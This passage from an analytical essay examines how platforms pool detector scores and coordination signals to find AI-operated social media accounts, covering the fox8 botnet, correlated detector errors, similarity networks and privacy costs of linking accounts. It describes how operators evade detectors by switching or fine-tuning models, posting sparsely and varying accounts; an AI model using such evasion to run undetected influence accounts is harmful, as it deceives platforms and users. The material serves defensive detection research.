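More agreement can even make a conclusion less likely. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a police identity parade, in which witnesses try to pick the culprit from a line of people. The paper assumes that a witness normally picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. It also assumes that the procedure is flawed in one parade in a hundred (the suspect may be the only one who fits the description), and that each witness then has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not.

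If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses. It falls to 88% with five and 52% with thirteen, barely more than before anyone testified. Thirteen witnesses who are each right only about half the time should almost never all pick a guilty suspect in a fair parade. A biased parade, though rare, is a much better explanation of their agreement, and agreement produced by bias is not evidence of guilt. Gunn and colleagues compare this with a rule of ancient Jewish law that required the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges in ordinary capital cases, to acquit a defendant it unanimously found guilty.

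The same can happen with detectors. Suppose each detector independently judges 60% of human accounts correctly, and 60% of the accounts run by most operators. But one operator in ten runs accounts that each detector judges human 95% of the time. If two detectors both say "human", the odds that the account is human are multiplied by 1.5. Five unanimous "human" verdicts slightly favour a machine, and nine multiply the odds of a machine by more than six, because a real person's account would get nine "human" verdicts only 1% of the time, while the skilled operator's would get them 63% of the time.

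This reversal occurs only if detectors often flag real people. If they rarely do, nine "human" verdicts are the normal result for a human. The model of easy and hard operators has no reversal either, because detectors are wrong about misleading accounts exactly as consistently as they are right about easy ones. Agreement counts against a conclusion only if misleading cases produce more uniform verdicts than genuine ones. Li and Hai prove a version of this for the one-factor model. If errors are more correlated on bad cases than on good ones, near-unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of a good case than a moderate majority. In their data the two average correlations were almost equal, at about 0.60 and 0.58, though they differed for many pairs of models.

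In measured panels, unanimous votes usually seem to be informative, but much less so than they would be if the voters erred independently. Kohli's nine models all gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, compared with 63.1% of the rest. If their errors had been independent, the unanimous answers would have been wrong about once in 5,000 times rather than once in 11. Platforms with enough labelled cases could find the corresponding figure for accounts without modelling correlation, by counting how often known human users and known operators receive a unanimous "human" vote.

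## What more posts and more accounts can average away

So far, each platform has given one yes-or-no verdict about one account. But many detectors score single posts, and a platform can average those scores over hundreds of posts, or over several accounts that seem to share an operator. Averaging removes some errors almost completely but does not reduce others.

### Three parts of a score

Suppose a detector gives higher scores to posts that look more like a machine's. The score of one post from an AI-operated account can be written as

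score = μ + O + A + P.

Here μ is the average over all operators. The operator part, O, is how far this operator's posts lie above or below μ because of its language model, instructions and habits. The account part, A, is how far one account differs from the operator's other accounts, perhaps because its persona uses a lot of slang. The post part, P, changes from one post to the next. We assume that the parts are uncorrelated.

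If we average n posts from each of m accounts, the average contains mn different post parts and m different account parts, but the same operator part every time. Its variance is therefore

Var(O) + Var(A)/m + Var(P)/(mn).

More posts shrink only the post term, and more accounts shrink both the account and post terms. Neither affects the operator term. The table uses invented standard deviations of 5 for operators, 3 for accounts and 25 for posts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

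| Accounts | Posts from each | Operator variance | Account variance | Post variance | Standard deviation of the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 25 | 9 | 625 | 25.7 |
| 1 | 100 | 25 | 9 | 6.25 | 6.3 |
| 9 | 100 | 25 | 1 | 0.7 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 5.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first hundred posts. Adding eight more accounts helps a little, and adding the next 991 hardly helps at all, for the same reason that correlated verdicts have a limited effective number of votes.

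O is fixed for any one operator, so more data gives a more precise estimate of μ + O. Like adding voters to a majority, this makes the detector more likely to catch easy operators, for whom μ + O is above its threshold, and more likely to miss hard ones, for whom μ + O is below it.

Human accounts have the same three parts, with a person in place of the operator. Someone who writes stiffly may score high on post after post, so reading more of their posts will not clear them.

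### The case for collecting more text

The best argument for pooling posts is the proof by Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, that detection improves with more samples whenever human and machine text differ at all.

They measure the difference by the total variation distance δ, which is 0 if the two kinds of text have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. When a text is equally likely to be human or machine, the best possible detector is right (1 + δ)/2 of the time. Its AUC is at most

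1/2 + δ − δ²/2.

If δ is 0.1, the best detector is right 55% of the time and its AUC cannot exceed 0.595. Vinu Sadasivan and colleagues used this bound to argue that detection becomes impossible as language models approach human writing.

Chakraborty and colleagues reply that the bound concerns a single text, while an account on Twitter supplies many. If n texts come independently from the same source, the distance between the human and machine collections is

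1 − exp(−nC + o(n)).

C is a quantity called the Chernoff information, which is positive whenever the two distributions differ, and o(n) is a correction that becomes negligible relative to n. The distance therefore approaches 1 exponentially fast. To reach an AUC of ε, the best detector needs a number of texts on the order of

(1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − ε)).

So a small difference between human and machine writing only increases the number of texts needed for detection. Halving δ quadruples that number. A majority vote over posts shows the same pattern. If a detector classifies 55% of posts correctly, a majority vote needs about 270 independent posts to be right 95% of the time. At 52.5%, it needs about 1,080.

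An operator can respond by posting less from each account. The accounts that Linvill found had posted two or three times each, so waiting longer would not have yielded 270 posts from any one of them. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey from later the same year, suggests that one can get more samples from a chatbot or Twitter bot by prompting it repeatedly, but a teacher with a single essay cannot get more.

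Experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues support the direction of the theorem. They had language models continue the openings of news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, then tested several detectors on the results. With longer passages, the AUC of existing detectors rose from around 0.5 to 0.9. Paraphrasing the machine text lowered performance by about 15%, but longer passages still helped.

Another of their results looks too good. A simple classifier had an AUC of 0.73 on single texts and 0.97 on pairs of texts from the same class. Under the standard signal detection model, a second independent text should raise the AUC only to about 0.81. The pairing probably changed something besides the amount of evidence, perhaps by using the same texts in both training and test pairs. The two human texts in a pair may also have had different authors, whereas one person usually writes all the posts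 on a human account.

### What the best detector has to know

The theorem doesn't contradict the variance formula. If an operator's posts differ from human posts, some detector could tell them apart given enough posts. But the best detector in the proof compares how probable the posts are under the machine's distribution and under the human one, so building it requires knowing how this operator's setup writes. A platform facing a new operator has only a detector built from other operators' posts, and the theorem does not guarantee that averaging that detector's scores will work.

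The proof also treats the posts on a human account as independent draws from human writing in general, when they all come from one person. An AI-operated account only has to pass for one person. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that human diversity makes it hard for a language model to match the whole population, but diversity also gives an operator more people to imitate. If an operator's posts have the same distribution as a real person's, no detector can tell the two apart from text alone, however many posts it has.

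Chakraborty and colleagues do extend the theorem to texts that depend on one another. They assume that the expected value of the next text is a mixture of two things: the average of the earlier texts, with weight r, and the overall expected value, with weight 1 − r. (They write the weight as ρ, which here already stands for error correlation.) The texts fall into groups, such as sentences on one topic, and texts in different groups are independent. If group j has cⱼ texts and weight rⱼ, the number of texts needed is on the order of

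a + b + √(ab),

where a = (1/δ²) log(1/(1 − ε)) is the earlier requirement and b = (1/δ) Σ(cⱼ − 1)rⱼ is the cost of dependence. If every rⱼ is zero, b disappears and the first theorem returns.

Dependence created by a common operator is harder to average away. If the weight on earlier texts stays fixed below 1, the first few gradually lose their influence, and the average still settles at the overall expected value. But the weight on earlier posts keeps growing when the posts share an operator, because they provide more and more information about that operator's own average.

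With the invented numbers above, the lasting parts of the score for posts from one account have a variance of 25 + 9 = 34, and the best prediction of the next score gives the average of n earlier posts a weight of 34n/(34n + 625). That weight is 5% after one post, 84% after a hundred and 98% after a thousand. The average settles at the value for this account and operator, which may be on the wrong side of the threshold. Dividing the posts into groups doesn't make the groups independent, as the extended theorem requires, because all the posts share the same operator.

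### The fox8 botnet

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) is the best-documented early attempt to average text scores over real AI-operated accounts. Its language models and detectors are long out of date, but few later studies have such a large set of accounts from one real operator. Yang and Menczer found the accounts because ChatGPT often began its refusals with "as an AI language model", and some of these refusals were tweeted by mistake.

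A search for the phrase returned 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts. Most were false leads. Yang and Menczer checked 100 of the accounts by hand, and 76 probably belonged to people quoting ChatGPT. But some of the others kept linking to the same three suspicious websites, including fox8.news. They collected every account in the search results that linked to any of the three, which gave them a botnet of 1,140 accounts. For comparison, they took 1,140 human accounts whose tweets dated from years before ChatGPT.

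The accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency. They used stolen selfies, followed one another densely, and mixed original tweets, replies and retweets in similar proportions. Yang and Menczer note that these coordinated patterns could expose the botnet, but they also wanted a method that would detect bots outside it.

They first tried Botometer, a widely used program that considers more than 1,000 features of an account, including its profile, content and social network. Botometer, which was built before ChatGPT existed, gave nearly every fox8 account a score typical of a human, so its recall was close to zero. Because it misjudged nearly all of the operator's accounts, a majority vote over its 1,140 verdicts would also have been wrong.

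Yang and Menczer next tried two programs for recognising AI-written text. GPTZero gave the tweets near-zero probabilities of being AI-written. OpenAI's classifier also failed when they joined all of an account's tweets into one document, possibly because the tweets came from separate sessions. Its scores for individual tweets ranged from 0 to 100, so averaging them might still be useful.

The fox8 accounts did have a higher average, with a mean of 57.7 and a standard deviation of 2.6, compared with a mean of 48.6 and a standard deviation of 9.7 for the human accounts. Yang and Menczer found that a threshold of 52.7 gave the best F1 score, 0.84. F1 combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. They chose and scored the threshold on the same accounts, so even this figure may be slightly too high.

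Yang and Menczer then tried the method on Twitter at large. From a random sample of tweets posted in May 2023, they obtained 1,986 accounts with at least one English tweet that wasn't a retweet. The threshold flagged 815 of them, or 41%. They examined the 250 accounts with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious, none of which they could firmly attribute to a language model. Many had just one or two very short tweets, and texts as short as "thank you" and "amen" each scored above 60.

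### What the fox8 scores imply

If both sets of scores were normally distributed, the threshold of 52.7 would catch about 97% of the botnet and wrongly flag about 34% of the humans. These figures imply an F1 of 0.84, matching the published value, so the approximation seems reasonable. They also explain much of what happened on Twitter at large, because if 2% of accounts had been like fox8, only about 6% of the flags would have been correct.

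The 41% flagged is somewhat more than the 34% expected from humans alone. But among the 1,269 accounts with at least four suitable tweets, the scores did not differ significantly from those of the human accounts in the benchmark, so the excess came largely from accounts with too few posts to average. Averaging more posts per account therefore removed the error of reading the excess as evidence that about 12% of the accounts were AI-operated.

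The check of the 250 highest scorers is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because it would have missed most of a second botnet just like fox8. Very high scores were more typical of unusual humans than of fox8 accounts. Under the same approximation, the 250 accounts would have scored above roughly 60, and only about a fifth of the fox8 accounts scored that high.

The botnet accounts' scores also vary little, with a standard deviation of 2.6. The accounts had posted about 150 tweets on average, of which roughly 90 were original tweets or replies. If the scores of individual tweets were spread evenly from 0 to 100, their standard deviation would be 29, and the average of 90 independent tweets would have a standard deviation of about 3. Variation between tweets could therefore explain all of the observed spread. There is little sign of a part specific to each account, and the 1,140 accounts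 look like one long stream of posts from the same source.

The 2.6 also doesn't include any variation between operators, because all 1,140 accounts in the test had the same operator. The test measured fox8's average score precisely, but it gave no information about how much that average would vary from one operator to another.

Suppose another operator's accounts were just as uniform but had an average score of 50, which is still slightly more machine-like than the human average. The threshold would flag only about 15% of them and still flag 34% of humans, so a flag would be evidence that the account was human.

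More posts would make this worse. If they halved the standard deviation to 1.3, the detector would catch nearly all accounts of an operator averaging 57.7, but only about 2% of the accounts of an operator averaging 50. Taking a majority over several of the second operator's accounts would also lower the chance of catching that operator.

How often this happens depends on the operator variance, which cannot be estimated from the fox8 data. If operators' averages were normally distributed around 57.7 with a standard deviation of 5, about one operator in six would fall below the threshold. If they varied as much as the human accounts did, about 30% would, which happens to be the share of hard operators in the earlier model.

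### How far an operator can move its average

Later research gives reason to expect large differences between operators. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues had two openly available language models imitate particular Reddit and Telegram users in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026). The models received a description of each user based on earlier messages, and in half the cases they also saw the user's replies in similar discussions. This is close to the difficult case described above, in which an operator tries to match one person.

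One of the detectors they tested was trained on a different collection of social media posts. Its AUC was 0.81 on messages from the smaller model, Gemma, and 0.60 on messages from the larger one, Qwen. An operator could therefore remove most of this detector's advantage over chance by switching from Gemma to Qwen. The operator could also fine-tune a model on ordinary tweets. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) did this for between 3 cents and 26 dollars per model. They found that posts from the fine-tuned models were much harder to detect than posts from the original models, which a trained classifier had recognised with up to 99% accuracy.

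Trokhymovych and colleagues also trained new detectors on their imitations and tested them on the fox8 accounts, which were not in the training data. They averaged the message scores for each account, as Yang and Menczer had done three years before, with much better results. The last column of the table is an estimate of how many independent posts would have produced the same improvement under the standard signal detection model.

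| Language model behind the detector | AUC on one message | AUC on one account | Equivalent number of independent posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mBERT | 0.720 | 0.989 | 15 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.714 | 0.972 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.722 | 0.941 | 7 |

This is good evidence that averaging can turn a weak detector into a strong one. The AUC rises from 0.72 on single messages, which is of little use to a platform, to an excellent 0.989 on accounts.

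It is also evidence that the benefit runs out quickly. With 20 messages per account, the mBERT detector reached an AUC of about 0.97. If the messages had been independent, 20 of them should have given about 0.995, and 10 would have been enough for 0.97. The dataset holds up to 200 tweets per account, yet using a whole account helped only as much as 7 to 15 independent posts would have. Posts by one author have much in common, and averaging does not remove what they share.

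The three detectors are almost equally good on single posts, but their results on whole accounts differ widely. Accuracy on single posts is therefore a poor guide to which detector will benefit most from averaging. A platform would have no reason to prefer one of them when it has few posts per account, but when it has many, the detector whose errors vary most from post to post does best.

Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that their detectors may struggle against current bots, since the fox8 accounts gave themselves away and used an early model. The 0.989 result also comes from the same single operator as before. It shows that a detector can work on one operator it has never seen, which *TRACE-Bot* did not establish, but the next operator could still be hard to detect.

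Besides averaging the scores of an account's posts, Wang and colleagues computed their standard deviation, the highest and lowest score, and the share above a cutoff for *TRACE-Bot*. These could reveal an account that mixes human and machine posts, which an average would obscure. But the highest score tends to rise with the number of posts. If each of a person's posts independently has a 1% chance of looking strongly machine-written, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 posts will. None of these summaries will expose an account if the operator's setup makes every post look human.

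### Averaging over topics and time

A platform can also pool posts without first deciding which accounts belong together. Grimme, Pohl and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in Transformation*, were concerned that language models undermine methods that look for campaigns by clustering similar messages, because simple measures of similarity no longer capture such campaigns. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, proposed scoring each message with a detector and combining the scores by user, time window and topic. A campaign might then stand out as a burst of apparently artificial messages, even if the verdict on each message was uncertain.

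To test this, Grimme used GPT to generate messages and planted them in real social media streams. A detector based on the language model RoBERTa recognised them best, and its combined results revealed clear patterns of the planted campaigns. Grimme then applied the method to data from the 2024 US presidential election and found growing amounts of apparently AI-generated content and coordinated activity across users, time windows and topics.

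Only the planted campaigns contained messages known to be AI-generated. In the election data, a rise in detections could therefore reflect more AI-generated content, a change in how people wrote, or both. The planted messages also came from GPT models that Grimme had chosen, so finding them does not show how well the method would detect messages from an unfamiliar operator.

Looking for changes over time has an advantage over a fixed threshold because it can also reveal an operator whose posts the detector flags less often than human posts. Suppose a detector flags 34% of human posts, and a topic normally attracts 1,000 posts an hour. An operator adds 200 posts, of which the detector flags 60%. The share flagged rises to 38%, about three standard deviations above normal if the posts are independent. If the detector flags only 15% of the operator's posts, the share falls to 31%, which is also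 unusual. The method fails completely only if the detector flags the operator's posts exactly as often as everyone else's.

People's writing also changes with events. After a celebrity dies, thousands of users might post "amen" or something equally short, and the classifier that Yang and Menczer used would have given many of these posts high scores. The posts share a cause unrelated to any operator, so the calculation's assumption of independence fails.

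*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) similarly applies the commercial detector Pangram to campaign texts to compare candidates, states and periods, without trying to classify individual documents with certainty. A constant error rate does less harm to these comparisons than to the classification of a single document. But if one group of campaigns adopts a model whose text Pangram detects less often, the comparison will be biased however many texts it includes.

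A shift in a topic's average also doesn't identify the accounts behind it. In the example above, 1,000 of the 1,200 posts are human, and 340 of the 460 flagged posts are false positives. To act against the operator, the platform has to find the accounts that posted the 200 AI posts and show that the same operator runs them.

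## Similarity between accounts as evidence of one operator

Detectors err together on accounts that share an operator, which makes their vote on whether those accounts are AI-operated unreliable. The same correlation helps show whether two accounts share an operator, because accounts run by an operator with unusual habits will resemble one another in ways unrelated accounts rarely do.

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a general method in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*. They assume that authentic users act somewhat independently, so they treat "a surprising lack of independence" as evidence of coordination, without having to judge whether the accounts look human. If an operator is hard to detect, each account may pass for a person on every platform, yet the accounts may still share links, phrases or posting times that separate people would not.

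### Building a similarity network

In outline, the method works as follows:

1. Choose a trace that a common operator might leave, such as shared links, images, wording, hashtags or posting times.
2. Connect each account to the items it has used, for example every link it has posted.
3. Score each pair of accounts by how much their items overlap.
4. Discard the pairs whose overlap could easily be chance.
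5. Look for clusters among the accounts that are still connected.

Rare items should count for more than popular ones in the third step. A common method multiplies the number of times an account used an item by ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. Among a million accounts, a news story shared by half of them gets a weight of 1.1, and a page shared by only ten gets 11.5. The score for a pair of accounts is usually the cosine similarity of their weighted lists, which is 0 if they have no items in common and 1 if they used the same items in the same proportions.

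For the fourth step, Pacheco and colleagues often kept a fixed share of the strongest connections, such as the top 0.5%. Such a cutoff always keeps some connections, even in a population with no coordination.

### Matches that happen by chance

A match that is very unlikely for any two unrelated accounts can still be weak evidence of a common operator, because a large platform has so many pairs of accounts. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, and one in 1,000 posts a particular link. The chance that two unrelated accounts both post it is one in a million, but a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so about 500,000 pairs will match by chance. Those pairs all come from the 1,000 accounts that posted the link. Because each of these accounts matches all the others, they form a dense cluster that could pass for a campaign.

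If one operator runs ten accounts that all post the link, they add only 45 pairs that share an operator, fewer than one in 10,000 of the matching pairs.

A second trace that is equally rare and independent of the first greatly reduces the number of false pairs. On average, only one unrelated account would have both traces, and it would form ten false pairs with the operator's accounts, compared with the 45 genuine pairs. But people who post the same link often have the same interests. If one in ten of them also has the second trace, 100 unrelated accounts have both, and they form 4,950 pairs among themselves. The shared interest is a common cause of the traces, just as a shared operator is a common cause of the detectors' verdicts.

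Requiring several signals of a shared operator instead of one can sharply reduce the number of accounts flagged. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for agents with the same operator on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, using signals such as identical posts under different names and activity in the same ten-minute windows. Of 27,270 agents, 3,734 showed at least one signal, but only 20 showed three or more. The true number with a shared operator could lie anywhere between 20 and 3,734, depending on how often unrelated agents produce a signal by accident.

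Busy accounts are especially likely to match by chance. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by estimating how similar two accounts would be if they chose their items at random. The model preserves how active each account is and, on average, how popular each item is. For each pair, it draws 100,000 random comparisons and calculates a p-value, roughly the share of those comparisons at least as similar as the real pair.

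Correcting for activity can reverse a conclusion about whether two accounts are suspiciously similar. In data on a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts had nearly the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74. The p-value, which is the share of random pairs with the same level of activity that would be at least as similar, was below 0.01 for the less active pair and above 0.9 for the more active pair. Only the less active pair's similarity was therefore surprising. In the random model, the typical similarity of two equally active accounts rises from about 0.2 when each has used ten hashtags to above 0.9 when each has used 500, so a fixed cutoff would flag many genuine enthusiasts.

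Fewer than 1% of roughly 800,000 connected pairs had a p-value below 0.01. Chance would produce about that many, so one low p-value is weak evidence about a pair. Silva and colleagues instead combined the evidence by multiplying the p-values for retweets, hashtags and links, and then multiplying the results across all the accounts that a given account resembled. The resulting scores had a mean AUC of about 0.75 over nine known operations.

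That average covers scores from 1.0 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one, whose accounts looked less coordinated than the ordinary accounts in the comparison. Only about half of the operations' accounts had been active enough to score. Silva and colleagues warn that the products are not true p-values, because neither the traces nor the partner accounts are independent. Multiplying them exaggerates the evidence in the same way as multiplying the likelihood ratios of correlated verdicts.

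Different random models keep different connections from the same data, which *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks* (2026) traces to what each model holds fixed. The model used by Silva and colleagues holds activity and popularity fixed but not topics or communities. Two football fans who never met would therefore look suspicious if most accounts in the data posted about politics.

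### X, Facebook and Telegram before the 2024 election

Cross-platform pooling needs links between accounts on different platforms, and few studies have looked for them. In *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, Cinus, Luceri and Minici (2024) studied posts about the US presidential election from May and June 2024. They collected about 6 million posts from 178,379 accounts on X, 4.3 million messages from 15,537 Telegram channels, and 46,310 posts from 6,137 Facebook pages and groups.

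They compared accounts by shared links and by text. For links, they took accounts that had shared at least ten different web addresses, dropped the most common and the rarest addresses, and scored how much the accounts overlapped in the rest. They then removed weak connections and poorly connected accounts until only dense clusters remained. For text, they looked for accounts that posted messages with nearly the same meaning within a day of each other. They compared text only within each platform, because a Telegram chat and a post on X differ too much in length and style, so all their cross-platform connections depend on shared links.

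The link analysis found a large cluster joining X accounts to Telegram channels, while the Facebook accounts remained mostly separate. The cluster promoted partisan and conspiratorial sites, above all the American far-right site The Gateway Pundit. About 1% of the Telegram channels were coordinated, but they posted nearly half of the Telegram messages that linked to a set of Russian state-affiliated sites. Counting both traces, Cinus and colleagues classed 764 accounts on X, 233 on Telegram and 25 on Facebook as coordinated.

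Cinus and colleagues rightly describe the Russian role only as potential interference, because nothing in the data identifies who ran the accounts. A Russian operation would promote Russian outlets, but so would people who ran Telegram channels and liked the footage. A shared list of links also doesn't show that one operator was active on both X and Telegram, since people who read the same partisan sites will share the same stories wherever they post. Cinus and colleagues did not test whether the overlaps exceeded chance and list such tests as future work.

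Only 1.3% of the coordinated accounts on Telegram, 0.5% on X and none on Facebook appeared in both the link and the text results. Cinus and colleagues take this to mean that different networks use different tactics. They may be right, but nearly every account is still suspected on the basis of one trace, without support from the other.

On Facebook, the text trace found 16 accounts, all belonging to The Young Turks, a left-leaning American news network. The trace correctly linked accounts with a common operator, but the network wasn't hiding that it ran them, and the researchers found almost nothing misleading in their posts.

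### Coordinated accounts on TikTok

TikTok offers fewer shared links and reposts to compare. Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, adapted the method to 1.35 million videos about the same election, which 362,000 users posted from August to October 2024. They added traces for the video itself and for its computer-transcribed speech. For both, they required two accounts to post near-identical material in the same second at least twice.

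These were some of the clusters they found. (Luceri and colleagues withheld the candidates' names.)

| Trace | Accounts | What else the accounts had in common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same hashtags in the same order, August | 68 | Candidate X's name in the username, the same watermark, posts minutes apart |
| Same hashtags in the same order, September | 68 | Political clips beside unrelated footage, such as chocolate-making |
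| Links to the same website, August | 16 | Candidate Y's name in the username, identical posts with no hashtags |
| Same speech at the same second, August | 102 | Candidate Y's name in the username |
| Near-identical video at the same second, August | 67 | Candidate Y's name in the username |

The last column makes this study more convincing than the cross-platform one. Luceri and colleagues did not use watermarks or usernames to find the clusters, so both are additional evidence. A candidate's name in a username is weak evidence by itself, since real supporters choose such names too. But 68 accounts with the same name, watermark and hashtags, posting one after another, almost certainly had a common organiser. It is harder to say whether that organiser was one operator or a team of volunteers with a shared folder of videos.

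Different traces again led to largely different accounts, even within the campaign for candidate Y. A platform that relied on one trace would have missed most of that network. Luceri and colleagues conclude that detection has to combine several weak signals, which is also pooling, but of traces rather than verdicts.

Some traces failed to identify coordinated accounts. TikTok lets users answer a comment with a video or place their own video beside someone else's. Accounts that did this to the same targets turned out to be ordinary users arguing about politics, who shared strong views but no common timing or script.

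### Coordination does not imply a machine

Finding a common operator does not show that the operator uses AI. The Young Turks accounts are one example. In data from the 2018 US midterm elections, the largest cluster that Pacheco and colleagues found on one day had 404 accounts, all posting through an app called Backfire Trump. The app tweeted at President Trump on behalf of supporters of stricter gun laws whenever someone died from gun violence. Buttons for sharing news stories also make strangers post identical messages. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that viral trends usually align people through emotion or shared identity, without deliberate strategy.

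Pacheco and colleagues ran a bot-detection program on the coordinated accounts in three of their case studies. Coordinated accounts were more likely than others to get high bot scores, but in two of the three cases most of them scored as human. The same family of programs later misclassified nearly all of the fox8 botnet. Still, the accounts dated from before language models were widely available, and there is little reason to think that most were automated.

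AI-written text is no better a guide. Cinus and colleagues ran a detector on their data and found that coordinated accounts used more AI-written text than other accounts on Telegram, less on Facebook and about the same amount on X. On TikTok, more than a third of the videos from one cluster had synthetic voices, but a person can write a script and have software read it aloud.

Coordination can be strong evidence that an account is AI-operated without being enough to establish it. If 30% of AI-operated accounts belong to a detectable cluster and only 1% of human accounts do, membership raises the odds that an account is AI-operated by a factor of 30. But if 2% of all accounts are AI-operated, 62% of the accounts in these clusters are human.

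Linking is more powerful when a platform already has proof about one account. Suppose an operator runs 100 accounts, each with a 2% chance of making a mistake that gives it away, such as posting a chatbot's error message. There is an 87% chance that at least one account does so. If the platform can link the others to that account, it can expose accounts that every detector judges to be human. Running more accounts therefore makes a hard-to-detect operator easier to expose, whereas a majority vote over the same accounts would help it pass as human. Linking helps only if the operator's accounts all share the same label, and Meta has found mixed networks in which they do not.

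### Whether a swarm can avoid leaving traces

The method depends on accounts resembling one another, and an operator can use a language model to make them differ. Schroeder and colleagues call anomalous patterns of coordination "imperfect fingerprints" and expect attackers to train swarms to imitate the statistics of real grassroots movements. Real movements also come in sudden bursts, so a platform can't treat every burst as suspicious.

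One reply comes from Menczer, a co-author of that warning. He says in *Swarms of AI bots can sway people's beliefs* that agents may look different, but their underlying objectives often produce patterns in timing, movement through the network and narrative that are unlikely to occur naturally. An operator can vary how its accounts speak, but they must sometimes push in the same direction to be useful to it.

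*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for treating similarity as evidence of one operator. The researchers simulated a social network with 50 AI agents, ten of which were assigned to promote a candidate and a hashtag. Even when these ten did not know who their teammates were, their posts had an average similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.62 for the other agents. The similarity of what they re-shared was 0.28, compared with 0.11. Telling them who their teammates were raised the figures only to 0.90 and 0.31.

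This shows that a common goal can produce coordination without communication. It is weaker evidence that the coordination would be recognisable, because the ten agents had nearly the same instructions and no reason to hide, while the other 40 represented two opposing political camps and had no campaign to run. A fairer test would compare the agents with real volunteers for the same candidate, who also have a common goal.

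Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran a test closer to a platform's problem. They had a language model write campaigns about fictional events for groups of five to 20 invented channels, and added these to real data from 195 Telegram channels, so they knew exactly which channels belonged to each campaign. Detectors based on identical text, shared links or close timing were perfect or nearly perfect when a campaign left that trace, and no better than chance when it didn't.

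A detector that compared the meaning of posts did much better. It found every campaign that posted its message four times a day per channel, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. This supports Menczer, since the message itself revealed the campaigns. But the detector mostly missed quieter campaigns, which posted one vague message a day in each channel's own voice. On average, fewer than one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. To catch eight of the ten campaign channels, it also had to flag 16.6% of the real ones, which is about 32 channels, or four wrong flags for each right one.

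Antonakaki and Ioannidis also repeated the test in a simulation where AI agents played the ordinary channels as well, and no detector worked. The ordinary channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as real channels are, because they all used the same language model to react to the same news. A shared model can therefore also make accounts look as if they have a shared operator. As more people use the same few models to write their posts, similar text will become weaker evidence that accounts belong together.

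### Linking before pooling

Pooling across platforms is reliable only if the accounts are linked correctly. Wrong links break the assumption that all the accounts have the same label, and a majority vote cannot correct that error.

Suppose a platform has wrongly linked a person's account to eight AI-operated accounts, and each account is judged by a detector that is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The detector on the person's own platform would judge their account to be AI-operated 40% of the time, while the majority of the nine verdicts would do so 69% of the time. More accurate detectors make the majority's error more likely. At 75% accuracy, the person's risk of being misjudged is 25% from their own platform's detector and 91% from the majority, because the other eight verdicts are more often right about accounts that have nothing to do with this person.

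Small error rates in linking also add up. If eight links connect nine accounts and each link is 95% certain, independently of the others, the chance that all nine belong together is 66%. Many methods count any chain of connections as one cluster, so a single false link can merge a campaign with a group of its genuine supporters, some of whom may be its victims. In the simulation by Antonakaki and Ioannidis, the detectors wrongly flagged some ordinary channels that had picked up a campaign's claims.

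Using the same evidence to link accounts and to judge them creates a subtler problem. If a platform links accounts because their writing is similar, and then runs nine text detectors on them, it has selected accounts on which the detectors will tend to make the same mistake. The detectors will agree more often, but their combined verdict will be no more reliable. The platform could avoid some of this by linking accounts with one kind of evidence, such as login records, and judging them with another, such as text.

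### The privacy cost

Wrong links harm people by attaching them to someone else's accounts, but correct links can also harm people who post under a real name on one platform and a pseudonym on another to keep an employer, a family or a government from connecting the two. Schroeder and colleagues warn that real-identity policies could endanger dissidents, activists and whistleblowers who rely on anonymity. A system that links accounts across platforms could expose the same people without asking for their names.

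Most of those affected would be ordinary users. In the earlier example, 2% of the sets of nine accounts were AI-operated, so a system that linked every set would link the accounts of 49 people for each operator it found.

The errors may also fall mainly on particular political groups. At the threshold needed to catch the quiet campaign, the detector that Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested wrongly flagged 27% of the channels aligned with Iran, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some groups had only a few channels, so the rates are uncertain, but communities that repeat the same sources will look more coordinated than others. Luceri and colleagues acknowledge that authorities could use such methods to suppress dissent. In *Navigating Coordination and Inauthentic Behaviour*, Giglietto, Graham and Righetti (2026) also warn of false positives, silenced activism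 and opaque enforcement.

Platforms could avoid linking most people's accounts by linking only those that at least one platform already suspects. But this would also leave out the operators who are hardest to detect, whose accounts seldom arouse suspicion on any platform.

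## Pooling rules, shared verdicts and people wrongly flagged

Two platforms that believe they host the same operator's accounts have to decide what to tell each other. They could exchange verdicts, scores, raw evidence or lists of accounts that seem to belong together. The choice affects how much each platform learns and how easily it could count the same evidence twice.

### What platforms can exchange

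A bare verdict reveals the least about the account holder but is hard to use. The receiving platform cannot weight a "machine" verdict without knowing how often the detector flags AI-operated accounts and how often it flags humans. It also cannot tell whether the verdict rests on evidence the platform already has.

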